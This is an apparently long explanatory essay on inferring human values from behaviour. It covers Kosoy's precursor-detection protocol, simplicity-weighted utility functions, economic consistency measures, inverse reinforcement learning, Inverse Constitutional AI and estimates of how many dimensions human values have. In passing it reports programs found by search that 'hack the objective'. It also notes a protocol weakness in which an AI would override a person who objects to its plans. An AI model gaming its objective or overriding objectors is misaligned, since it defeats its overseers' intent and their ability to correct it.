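In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy explains how a hypothesis settles that question. If the physical world would look different had a program's output been different, then the world is running that program. The same test applies to people, if we assume that a person is a program that takes in a history of observations and outputs actions.

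The AI then looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The engineer who switched it on is a precursor, and so is a cat that could have chewed through the cable. Many programs could produce the engineer's actions, so the AI picks the program and utility function with the highest g − K(U). It can narrow down the candidates by looking for a precursor that is in close causal contact with it and has a g in the range expected of a human. Finally, it acts on that person's utility function, or on some combination if several candidates remain.

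The protocol takes the person as she was before the AI began to affect her, so that the AI can't make its task easier by changing what she wants. Her whole policy is still available, because a program specifies what she would do in situations she hasn't yet encountered.

Kosoy suspects that a later version of the measure would also look beyond outward behaviour and interpret part of a person's inner mental life as input and output, much as if the person were using a computer in their head. Joan's reasoning before she orders might then determine whether she is sociable or afraid of looking mean.

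Kosoy acknowledges that the definition of a precursor may have major conceptual holes. She also had no concrete plan for a classifier that could reliably tell humans from other agents, since that needs knowledge from outside computer science. Another weakness she lists is that once the AI is confident it has found the right person, it will defer to that person only as far as the inferred utility function requires. This makes errors of inference more serious, because a person who objects to the AI's plans has no special power to stop them.

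The underlying theory also restricted which values the AI could infer. Kosoy and Appel found that their agents had to obey a *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations never makes the world worse. A selfish agent must then see death as the worst possible outcome and always welcome extra copies of itself. They acknowledge that humans arguably have preferences that violate the principle, since we can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. A method bound by it could not infer the values of someone who would rather die than be tortured. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution".

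The protocol has since been renamed twice, first to Physicalist Superimitation in the 2023 account, because the AI is supposed to pursue a person's goals better than the person does, and then to Computational Superimitation in another note. Kosoy described it as still informal, and the case for her wider mathematical theory of agents doesn't depend on it. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her undated funding appeal for the research group she runs with Appel, calls the protocol "one candidate approach". The group was then mainly studying how learners exploit structure in the world, how agents reason about their own computations, and how several agents interact. More recent papers by Kosoy and Appel concern online learning and robust decision-making, which could support such a protocol but don't infer anybody's values.

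Kosoy hopes to eventually build a superintelligent AI based on this protocol or on something that evolves from it. Before that, she wants the theory to be much more developed, with its assumptions tied to cognitive science and evolutionary biology and tested on scaled-down models. For now, the evidence that the measure would find a real person's values is theoretical.

### What a fallible person leaves open

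Kosoy writes that one can presumably infer an agent's utility function almost perfectly only when g is very large. But such an agent is already close to optimal, so it has little need for an AI's help. At lower g, errors in the inferred function might cancel out whatever the AI gains by optimising harder.

The invented figures for Joan show why. Suppose a variant of her utility function gives slightly more importance to money and takes 5 more bits to state, and she serves it equally well. The variant is only 32 times less probable than the original, so dozens of such variants could together be more probable than it is. Joan would behave almost the same under any of them, but an AI that pursued one with far more power than she has could reach outcomes where the variant differs greatly from the original.

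When Kosoy first presented PreDCA, she suspected that one could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or with some cautious rule. The 2023 account instead describes advantages an AI could have over the person that might outweigh the errors. One option is to give the AI more ways to observe and act than the person has. Kosoy finds that disappointing, since an AI ought to be better at thinking too, and prefers an AI that can run computations faster than the person or run ones that the person can't. Either advantage might let the AI satisfy Joan's values better than she does, without making the estimate of those values more accurate.

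Even a perfect agent's policy doesn't single out one utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, the two must agree, in the neighbourhood of every possible history, up to a change of scale and zero point. A commenter asked whether one could alter a utility function far from anything the ideal policy does, for example by making a strange Go position worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture as stated, because one can set the utility of everything that follows an action the agent never chooses to zero, and the agent will behave as before. Another commenter constructed a counterexample in which the agent always chooses the same action. Other versions of the conjecture might still be true.

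The same gap appeared in inverse reinforcement learning, where a person's behaviour doesn't determine the rewards for situations they never enter. If Joan would never set foot in a casino, her behaviour puts an upper limit on how good her life after a visit could be, but it doesn't distinguish mild boredom from ruin. Kosoy's formula fills this gap by choosing the option with the smaller K(U), even though nothing about Joan makes the shorter description the true one.

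Some critics doubt that people have utility functions. Kosoy answers that asking whether an AI is good or safe already assumes that we have more or less definite values. She compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She thinks that if a person turns out to be several agents, they may effectively behave as one, and that the theory will need extending if they don't.

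The comparison works if the possible answers lie close together. Astronomers who drew the sun's edge differently would still place its centre in nearly the same spot. But two equally good ways of assigning Joan a utility function could imply that quite different lives are best for her.

### Felt happiness and happiness on reflection

A more specific objection is that the formula favors what a person seems to want now over what she would want if she thought it through. Let U_felt measure happiness by certain chemical states in the brain. Let U_reflective measure the happiness that Joan would endorse after careful thought, which excludes being drugged in a vat. An ordinary human life serves both about equally well, but U_reflective is probably longer because it has to state what doesn't count, so the formula would favor U_felt.

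Suppose U_felt takes 50 bits, U_reflective takes 70, and g is 80 bits for each. The weights are then 2^30 and 2^10, which makes felt happiness about a million times more probable, and an AI that maximised felt happiness would have a strong reason to build the vats.

One defence is that Joan's policy covers situations in which the two functions disagree. Suppose that a drug offers permanent bliss and that she would refuse it. If a 30-bit policy of taking the drug at every opportunity produces more felt happiness than her own policy, the share of policies that serve U_felt at least as well as hers is at least 2^(−30). Her g for U_felt is then at most 30 bits, and its weight falls to 2^(−20) or less. The weight of U_reflective stays at 2^10, which is at least 2^30 times as large.

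This defence works only if such drugs are common in the situations over which the formula averages. U(π) is an expected value, so if the drug is rare, a crude policy of seeking it will usually do worse than Joan overall. A policy of living exactly as she does except for accepting the drug would do better, but it takes about 1,000 bits to state and adds almost nothing to the share. Joan's refusal would then have almost no effect on the weights. Human history contains few offers of permanent bliss, so the objection seems sound for an AI that averages over ordinary human circumstances.

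Defenders of the proposal also hope that simplicity will filter out a person's mistakes, because a utility function that includes them should be longer than one that doesn't. This is plausible for irregular mistakes, such as occasionally misreading a price, but it fails for mistakes that follow a short rule. For example, "prefer pleasure now" takes few bits to describe, and someone who keeps giving in to temptation follows it more closely than she follows her considered plans, so her lapses would raise g for the wrong utility function.

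### Can anyone calculate the weights?

No program can compute K(U) for every utility function, so no computer could follow the formula exactly. Kosoy answers that the formula specifies what the AI should aim at, and that the AI would approximate it as it does everything else it can't work out. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she compares this to learning algorithms that come ever closer to ideal Bayesian behaviour without tracking every hypothesis. She concedes that nobody yet knows the details of a feasible algorithm for the protocol.

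The objection is therefore not fatal, but the weight is harder to approximate than description length alone. When we search for a short description of U, we can only overestimate K(U), so the true weight may be higher than our estimate. We may also miss some policies that do as well as the person, which would make their share look too small and g too large, so the true weight may instead be lower. A better search could therefore raise or lower any candidate's weight, and a provisional winner has no guaranteed minimum. An AI acting on provisional weights would need to allow for that.

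Penalizing running time, as Kosoy intends to do anyway, would help, because a search could then ignore very slow programs and stop. There would still be an enormous number of candidate policies.

### Two related proposals

Other researchers have also combined a simplicity prior with a test of how well a goal explains behaviour. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Caspar Oesterheld (2016) tried to state precisely the ethical view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. His model worlds are cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. The cells aren't labelled as agents or preferences, so he uses Bayesian inference to assign preferences to physical structures. A utility function gains probability if it is simple and if having it would make the structure's behaviour likely.

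Kosoy's division by the share of random policies plays the same role as the likelihood in Oesterheld's calculation, since both determine how strongly behaviour supports a given utility function. But Kosoy wants to find one user and help her, whereas Oesterheld wants to judge the history of a whole world by the preferences of everyone in it. An error about one person's preferences would have only a small effect on Oesterheld's total, but any tendency to mistake habits for preferences would affect the preferences inferred for every structure in the world. Oesterheld presents the formalisation as a first step that nobody can apply directly.

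In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) start from Dennett's observation that we describe some systems by their mechanism and others by their beliefs and goals. They call a system a *device* if we describe it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes's rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent or a device, based only on its behaviour.

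Kosoy's formula contains a similar comparison. The function "do exactly what Joan does" in effect describes her as a device, and its weight is always about 2^0. If another utility function has a weight well above that, Joan is better explained as someone with a goal than as a mechanism. A thermostat could hardly pass this test by a wide margin. If 30 bits describe everything it does, g can't exceed about 30 bits for any goal, and stating the goal uses up some of those bits.

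Orseau and colleagues illustrated their method with the paths of an object moving through a toy grid world, calculating for each path whether the object was more probably an agent or a device. These early experiments concern a simpler question than Joan's. When an object heads for one corner of a grid, there is at most one goal to find, and nobody needs to know whether the object would endorse it on reflection. The method can also be misleading when applied to a person with systematic biases. If it models agents as good optimisers, someone who wants to save money but regularly misreads prices will look like an agent with an odd goal or like a device, and neither description separates her desire to save from her errors in reading prices.

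## Which working methods look for short descriptions of preferences?

Economists, roboticists, language-model researchers and psychologists all have methods that look for a short description of recorded choices. Each method limits its descriptions to a format that a computer can search, such as rankings, prohibitions, English sentences or small programs. The basic proposal requires searching for a planner and a reward function together, and none of these methods does that. Either the researchers fix the planner in advance or the format doesn't represent a planner separately.

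### The fewest preference orderings

The standard economic account assumes that a person has a single ranking of all the options and chooses the highest-ranked one on the menu. Her choices are then consistent, meaning that if she picks an option from a large menu, she also picks it from any smaller menu that contains it. People often break this rule. In a well-known example, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs.

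*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) explains such choices with several orderings. The data are a person's choices from every possible menu drawn from N options. A set of orderings explains the data if each chosen option ranks highest on its menu in at least one of them, and the best explanation uses the fewest orderings. The diner needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. This fits a natural explanation of his behaviour, which is that a chef who offers frog's legs probably also knows how to cook a steak.

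They prove that N − 1 orderings are always enough to explain a person's choices among N options. For any option b that she does not choose from the full menu, these can be the orderings that put one of the other options first and b second. When she chooses something other than b, the ordering that starts with her choice explains it. When she chooses b, the menu must lack at least one option x, and the ordering that starts with x puts b above everything available.

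They also prove that almost all patterns of choice need the full N − 1 orderings when N is large. If someone's choices among many options need only two or three, that is good evidence that the choices have some structure.

The number of orderings is only a rough measure of length, though. Ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, and listing a choice from each takes about 2,290 bits. Nine orderings take 196 bits to write down, but the receiver also has to know which ordering applies to which menu. Stating that menu by menu takes another 3,211 bits, so the explanation is longer than the list it explains. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude in this respect. The two orderings for the diner are appealing partly because the rule for switching between them is simple, but the measure doesn't count that rule.

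The smallest set of orderings can also miss a simple explanation. Some people always choose the second-cheapest wine on the list. Explaining this takes log₂ N orderings, rounded up, for a list of N wines, so 16 wines need four. The obvious explanation is that these people want to save money and believe the cheapest wine is undrinkable. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale takes even more orderings to explain. With 100 candidates, it takes more than 40, although "pick the middle one" is a complete description. Orderings have no term for "second" or "middle", just as the sender's vocabulary had no word for "friend".

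Finding the smallest set can be difficult too. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) proved in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that the problem is NP-complete when the record covers an arbitrary collection of menus, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The problem is easier when the record covers every menu, but such a record has about 2^N entries.

The orderings summarise a person's choices, but the method does not identify any of them as the person's values. The 2002 paper gives the example of someone who does the most moral thing available unless it would require too great a sacrifice, in which case he does whatever suits him best. Two orderings explain his choices, one moral and one selfish. The selfish ordering could be part of what he values or a lapse from his values, and counting orderings doesn't show which.

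In a related class of models, several utility functions contribute to every choice, instead of each menu being assigned to one of them. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* reports that, under an assumption about scale, five "reasons" are generically enough to explain each "mistake". This limits how complicated the explanation has to be, but doesn't determine which of the reasons the person would endorse.

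### The fewest swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, keep a single ordering and treat choices that don't fit it as mistakes. Their data are the menus a person faced, what she chose from each, and how often. If she chooses a from menu A, an ordering P needs one swap for every option in A that it ranks above a. The *swaps index* is the lowest average number of swaps that any ordering can achieve:

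I(f) = min over P of Σ f(A, a) · |{x in A : x P a}|,

where f(A, a) is the share of observations in which she faced A and chose a.

Suppose Joan's canteen starts serving soup, pasta and fish, and the till records 20 of her lunches. On 8 days she chooses soup over pasta, on 8 days pasta over fish, and on 2 days fish over soup. On the other 2 days the canteen offers all three and she takes pasta. No single ordering of the dishes fits all these choices, because her choices between pairs form a cycle. Three dishes have only six possible orderings, so we can check them all.

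| Ordering, best first | Soup over pasta (8 days) | Pasta over fish (8 days) | Pasta from all three (2 days) | Fish over soup (2 days) | Total swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta, fish | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pasta, fish, soup | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Pasta, soup, fish | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Fish, soup, pasta | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Soup, fish, pasta | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Fish, pasta, soup | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 18 |

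The ordering soup, pasta, fish needs the fewest swaps, 4 in 20 lunches, so the index is 0.2. On this account, Joan made a mistake on each of the last four days.

That conclusion is open to dispute, because Joan never took soup on a day when fish was also available. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed ranking option A above option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. Their rule puts fish above soup. The swaps index reverses that order because the 16 choices involving pasta outweigh the 2 direct choices between soup and fish.

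The index is close to a two-part code. Every ordering of k options takes log₂(k!) bits to state, so L(model) is the same for all of them and only the mistakes affect which ordering is chosen. Suppose each better dish that Joan passes over counts as one swap and makes her choice eight times less probable. Each swap then adds 3 bits, so the ordering with the fewest swaps gives the shortest code.

Unlike Kalai and colleagues, Apesteguia and Ballester make a claim about what is good for the person. They prove that fewest swaps recovers her true ordering if, for every pair of options, she chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one from the menus that contain both (and strictly more often if she ever faces the two alone). Several standard models of error satisfy this condition, including ones in which people misjudge each option by a random amount or occasionally fail to pick the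 best one. Because Joan's choices are circular, her 20 lunches don't satisfy it under any ordering, so the theorem doesn't apply to the result in the table.

The condition fails when people overlook options. If Joan rarely notices the salad at the back of the counter, she rarely chooses it, however much she would enjoy it. Similarly, Martin's inferred preference depends on his phone's settings. If it reminds him to run on four evenings out of ten, he runs on four and stays in on six, so the ordering with the fewest swaps puts staying in first. If he sets reminders for six evenings, that ordering puts running first. Lu and Netzer extended the index to shoppers who can buy any quantity of each good, and again found that recovering the true preference requires a condition that only some models of behaviour satisfy.

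There are about 3 × 10^29 ways to order 28 options, too many to check one by one. Apesteguia and Ballester show that finding the best ordering is equivalent to the *linear ordering problem*, for which computer scientists have developed exact and approximate algorithms.

They tried the index on an earlier experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose between bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy participants were consistent. For the other 58, the index measures both the number of inconsistencies and how serious they are. One participant's choices become consistent if we discard two of them, but fitting those two takes five swaps. Another participant has three inconsistent choices that need only one swap each. Still, ranking the 58 by swaps gave nearly the same order as ranking them by discarded choices, with a correlation of 0.97.

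### Goals and prohibitions

Roboticists often have recordings of someone performing a task and want to work out what the task was. A reward for each square the person visits can't easily express a task that depends on order, such as "if you enter a blue square, touch a brown one before you reach the yellow one". Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, therefore infer a *task specification*, which is a set of acceptable paths. Each path either accomplishes the task or doesn't. They look for the specification φ that maximises

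Pr(X | M, φ) · Pr(φ),

where X is the set of demonstrations and M describes how actions change the state of the world. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a two-part length, as it did for Bayesian IRL. The planner is also familiar. It is a version of the maximum-entropy planner that allows for chance events, so the demonstrator probably succeeds but may not.

As a result, the method can learn a task from a failed attempt. In one example, an agent heads for a yellow square and steers around red ones, but wind blows it off course and it never arrives. "Reach yellow and avoid red" still explains its moves well.

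Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave the prior Pr(φ) open, so their method favours small specifications only if the user chooses a prior that does. Without such a prior or a restricted list of candidates, the answer can be useless. For example, when there is no wind, the goal "follow one of the recorded paths" fits at least as well as any broader goal that allows those paths. The utility function that rewards exactly what Joan does has the same problem. Researchers in the older field of grammatical inference deal with it by searching for the smallest *automaton*, a simple rule-following machine, that accepts one set of strings and rejects another.

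Tasks that depend on order take a lot of computation to search because the whole history can matter. With four possible actions, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia store the possibilities in a *binary decision diagram*, which merges branches that lead to the same outcome. They prove that the diagram grows at most linearly with the length of the demonstration, which reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial.

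Specifications are also easy to combine. A path satisfies "avoid lava and reach the door" exactly when it satisfies both parts. If two rewards are added instead, a large reward for reaching the door could outweigh the penalty for crossing lava.

The result is a claim about what the demonstrator was trying to do, given the assumed planner, so it goes beyond summarizing their movements. But people don't necessarily value the tasks they do. For example, "Reach the office by nine" may perfectly describe a commuter's mornings even if he hates the office.

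In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start from a simple reward, such as reaching a goal by a short path, and add a few *constraints* that forbid particular states, actions or features. Under the maximum-entropy planner, forbidding something that no demonstrator did rules out other paths and makes the recorded ones more probable. Suppose the model gives each walker a 50% chance of crossing a certain square, but none of 20 walkers crosses it. Forbidding the square doubles the probability of each recorded walk, which shortens the description of the walks by 20 bits in total.

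Taken to its limit, this would forbid everything that nobody happened to do. A penalty on the number of constraints would prevent that, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of candidate constraints. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time, choosing whichever eliminates the paths with the most total probability, and stop when the next one improves the fit by less than a set threshold. They prove that the constraints found this way always eliminate at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

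The threshold serves a similar purpose to L(model), but it applies to the average fit and stays the same however many demonstrations there are. In a two-part code, by contrast, a longer record justifies more constraints.

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on 100 simulated journeys along the bottom of a 9-by-9 grid. It found constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Travellers heading right would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed, so its absence was not evidence of a ban. For the second test, they learned the reward from walks across an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle placed there. The method detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others.

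A moral rule such as "never lie" is shorter as a constraint than as a penalty for every lie, but the method can learn only constraints that every demonstration respects. If a vegetarian eats meat once, at a wedding, the method can no longer infer that she avoids meat. It also doesn't separate what a person refuses to do from what she is unable to do. Scobee and Sastry's examples include a speed limit and a weak engine, and both appear in the output as forbidden states or actions.

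### Lists of written principles

Another approach describes in plain English the pairwise judgements that developers use to train language models. In a technique called Constitutional AI, developers write down a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process by starting with the judgements and searching for the principles. They describe it as a compression task, with the objective

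maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over all c with |c| ≤ n.

Here p_o is the set of original judgements, c is a constitution of at most n principles in plain English, and p_M(c) is the set of judgements that a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets match. The search has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees a pair of answers and the winner, and proposes principles that might explain the result, such as "select the more polite output".
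2. **Cluster.** An algorithm groups proposals with similar meanings.
3. **Sample.** The algorithm picks one principle at random from each group.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and answers that it favours the first text, favours the second or isn't relevant.
5. **Filter.** The algorithm discards principles that don't help to reproduce the judgements or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect answers and keeps the top n.

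When Findeis and colleagues removed the testing and filtering steps, performance fell on every dataset they tried, and the constitutions did no better than chance on judgements that went against the model's own preferences.

A model that follows the constitution was compared with a *default judge*, the same kind of model told only to pick the better answer. In the table, "reversed" means the winner and loser of every pair were swapped.

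| Dataset | Judgements used | Agreement with the original judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, from three known principles | 30 per set | Above the default judge for arbitrary tastes (such as cats over dogs) and for reversed norms; about as high for ordinary norms |
| AlpacaEval, as labelled | 65 to build, 65 to test | About the same as the default judge |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 65 to build, 65 to test | 66%, against 27% for the default judge |
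| AlpacaEval, reversed, larger sample | 324 to build, 324 to test | 61%, against 34% for the default judge |
| Chatbot Arena, two users | 9 and 12, none held back | Above the default judge for the same user; transferred poorly to the other |
| PRISM, two groups by region of birth | 30 and 80, none held back | Above the default judge for the same group; did not transfer well to the other |

The reversed AlpacaEval result is less impressive than it looks, because the instruction "choose the worse answer" is shorter than the constitutions and, if a model followed it exactly, would fit the labels better. A judge that agrees with 27% of the reversed labels would agree with 73% if it always chose the answer it thought worse. In the larger sample, it would agree with 66%. The constitutions still show that the method can extract preferences the model doesn't share, and people can read and edit them.

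The constitutions also don't compress much in the literal sense. Nine judgements between two answers take nine bits to list. The first Chatbot Arena user's constitution has three principles, and in our 32-word vocabulary, three principles of five words each take 90 bits, including the word that ends each one. At 61% agreement, a constitution saves only about 0.035 bits per judgement compared with a raw list, or 11 bits over 324 judgements, so recovering 90 bits would take roughly 2,600 judgements. Limiting the list to n principles makes it easy to read but doesn't ensure that the whole description is shorter than the data.

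A principle such as "Select the more polite output" can be only five words long because the language model has already learned what politeness is, and the objective does not count the length of that knowledge. How much a constitution conveys therefore depends on which model uses it, and the constant in the invariance theorem here includes everything one model has learned and another hasn't. On the reversed labels, GPT-4o could follow constitutions it had generated itself, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same texts. Anthropic's Claude models followed one of them with a moderate loss of accuracy.

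The model can also predict fairly well what people usually like. With no constitution, the default judge would agree with about 73% of the original AlpacaEval labels. A constitution mostly records how a group's preferences differ from the model's default predictions. It leaves out the preferences that the group shares with everyone else, so it omits most of the group's values.

Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases. They generated and tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand and checked those on about 13,000 judgements. A preference for overly long answers matched 57% of the relevant judgements in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, and was relevant to almost every pair. A preference for numbered lists matched 73% in AlpacaEval, but was relevant to only 12% of pairs.

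The algorithm finds "prefer longer answers" the same way it finds "prefer truthful answers". It has no separate component for a planner, and the researchers decided which principles counted as biases. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can match people's judgements without having influenced them. They say the method gives information about a set of judgements, not about how the people who made them reasoned.

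### Short programs for behaviour

Psychologists often express a theory of choice as a small program that predicts what a person or animal will do next. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro and colleagues (2025) automated the writing of such programs with a system called CogFunSearch. According to *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), CogFunSearch uses a language model to modify candidate programs, searching for the one that gives the recorded choices the highest probability.

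CogFunSearch adapts FunSearch, a system that looks for solutions to mathematical problems by searching over code. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the advantage of this method, which produced programs that captured the structure of a problem, where a different search might have produced only a list of points. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, said he learned from reading the programs, and his team used symmetries they found there to narrow later searches. He also noted attempts to "hack the objective", in which programs scored well in ways the team had not intended.

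With a record of choices, the obvious way to do that is to copy the record into the program, which then predicts every choice with certainty. Testing on new choices exposes a pure copy, because the copy has no prediction for them. A penalty on length would also work. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), in which one language-model agent proposes strategies and another turns them into code, compares the resulting programs by the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC). For a program with k fitted numbers that gives the data a likelihood of L, this is

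AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

and lower is better. An extra fitted number is worth including only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times more probable. But the AIC doesn't count the text of the program, so it can rate a long program with two fitted numbers as simpler than a short one with three.

A system called AUTOCOG also designs the experiments. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes how language-model agents argue for competing theories, each written as a program, and devise experiments to distinguish between the theories. The system runs these experiments on human participants, then combines what it has learned into a new theory. Its theories predicted new choices better than either of the theories it started with. They also suggested that people's choices become less sensitive to a cue (a piece of information about an option)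 as the cue's value rises. A preregistered study with new participants confirmed this prediction.

That finding lets us predict more, but like the friend's influence on Joan, it could belong in either the reward function or the planner. If the cue is a restaurant's star rating, people may care less about the fifth star than about the second, or they may care equally about both but pay less attention at the top of the scale.

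The same doubt applies to variables that psychologists routinely call "values". A common model of an animal choosing between two levers keeps a number Q for each lever and updates it after every press:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the reward it has just received and α is the speed of learning. The model usually chooses the lever with the higher Q. Although researchers call Q the lever's value, it is closer to a belief about how much reward the lever gives. What the animal cares about enters through r, and the experimenter supplies that by deciding that a drop of juice counts as 1.

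A program may need further terms to fit behaviour well, such as a bonus for the lever the animal pressed last. Suppose Q is 0.6 for the left lever and 0.5 for the right, and the animal has just pressed right, which adds a bonus of 0.2. The right lever now scores 0.7, so the animal will probably press it again. Pressing right is the better choice if the bonus represents a liking for repetition, but a mistake if it represents a habit. The program and its predictions are the same under both interpretations.

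An experimenter could collect better evidence by changing how much the animal wants the juice. If it presses the lever to get juice, it should press less after drinking a lot of it, whereas an animal pressing out of habit should change less. A variable that fell after the drink, and also predicted the animal's choices in other tasks with the same juice, would be more likely to represent value. Maximising likelihood doesn't favour such a variable unless the record includes those changes. Even then, the language model chooses the variable names, and renaming a variable "value" doesn't change how well the program fits.

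## Do human values have a short description?

Human values may have a short description in a language that already has words for kindness and fairness, but nobody has shown that they have one in a language without such words. The two descriptions can differ enormously in length, and much of the disagreement about whether values are simple comes from people measuring different ones.

Length matters because it determines how much data a compression method needs. If the true account of a person takes D more bits to state than a simpler wrong one, but saves s bits on each recorded choice, it gives the shorter total only after about D/s choices. Joan's friend rule takes 10 extra bits and saves about half a bit per lunch, so it gives the shorter total after about 20 lunches. If the true account of her values were a million bits longer than a wrong one and saved as much per lunch, it would need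 about two million lunches, or 8,000 years at the canteen. A record of her whole life would contain far more choices than the till's record, but any value she rarely shows would save fewer bits per choice.

### How many demonstrations?

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values are compact. Evolution works through small genetic changes, which the post argues can adjust behaviour locally only if motivation passes through a few narrow channels. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is a hopeful sign, because we would expect it if the channels discarded information. An observer would then have only a few numbers to learn. The author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in its figures.

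The figures come from a theorem about learning from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of k known features. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The learner watches m demonstrations, estimates the demonstrator's average for each feature, and looks for a policy with similar averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than ε, provided that

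m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where γ is the discount factor. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Discount factor | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (looks about 10 steps ahead) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| 0.99 (looks about 100 steps ahead) | 120 million | 21.2 billion |

This agrees with the post, which puts the cost of learning complex values at 20 billion samples or more and the saving from low dimension at a factor of about 200. (The exact ratio is 177.)

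However, the theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough. It doesn't show that a learner with fewer would fail, so it can't support the post's conclusion that we are "doomed" if values have a thousand dimensions. In fact, far fewer are enough under the same assumptions. The factor k enters because the proof bounds the straight-line distance between two lists of k averages. But since the weights add up to at most 1, the error in total reward can't exceed the largest error in any single average. A learner that keeps every average within ε of the demonstrator's therefore needs only

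m ≥ 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

At a discount factor of 0.99, that is 12 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 million for 1,000, so the ratio between the two counts has fallen from 177 to 1.8.

The absolute numbers are also much too high. The post describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%, but ε is an amount of total reward, and total reward can reach 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The table's numbers are therefore for an error of at most 1% or 0.1% of the maximum. If we allow 10% of the maximum, the original formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000 features, whatever the discount factor.

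Abbeel and Ng's own experiments needed even fewer demonstrations. They simulated a grid with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99. With the post's settings, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations for this grid, but their learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few. It needed fewer again when they told it in advance which features carried reward, which supports the post's view that learning is easier with fewer relevant dimensions. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough for the learner to imitate each of five driving styles, including hitting as many cars as possible.

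As with the taxi routes, the learner can match the demonstrator's performance without recovering the true reward function, as Abbeel and Ng note. The guarantee also assumes that someone has supplied the right features, and finding those is a large part of the problem for human values.

The post suggests a more direct test. Researchers would ask people to compare many pairs of options that bear on their values and track how well earlier answers predict the next one. If values have about ten dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons.

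### Evidence from inside language models

The post also cites two studies of language models. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines *reward models*, which developers train on human judgements to score a language model's answers. Just before scoring an answer, a reward model represents it as a list of numbers, 2,048 in the smaller of the two models studied and 4,096 in the larger. For each of 550,000 pairs of answers, the team subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's list. They then applied principal component analysis to these differences.

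A few of the resulting directions accounted for much of the accuracy. In the smaller model, the first direction alone reached an average accuracy of 73.5% on a general benchmark, about the same as a scoring layer trained for the purpose (73.3%). Most of the other useful directions were among the first 40, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Five labelled examples of a new kind of preference, such as a preference for humour, were enough to find weights for 100 directions. These weights raised the smaller model's average accuracy across five new kinds of preference from 71% to 90%.

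It is less clear that these particular directions matter. When Luo and colleagues drew 100 directions at random and weighted them using the same five examples, the smaller model still reached 85%. In the larger model, random directions did slightly worse than the trained layer, so the principal components made more of a difference there. The levelling off at 100 may also reflect the tests, which covered only nine kinds of preference. Some of the 550,000 judgements came from a language model rather than from people. Luo and colleagues conclude that a single score is too simple to represent the full range of human preferences, which is a different lesson from the post's.

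Principal component analysis also has a version of the sign problem. It finds a line along which preferred and rejected answers differ, but which end is called positive is arbitrary. Luo and colleagues therefore have to consider each direction and its reverse, and they need labelled examples to tell which one people prefer.

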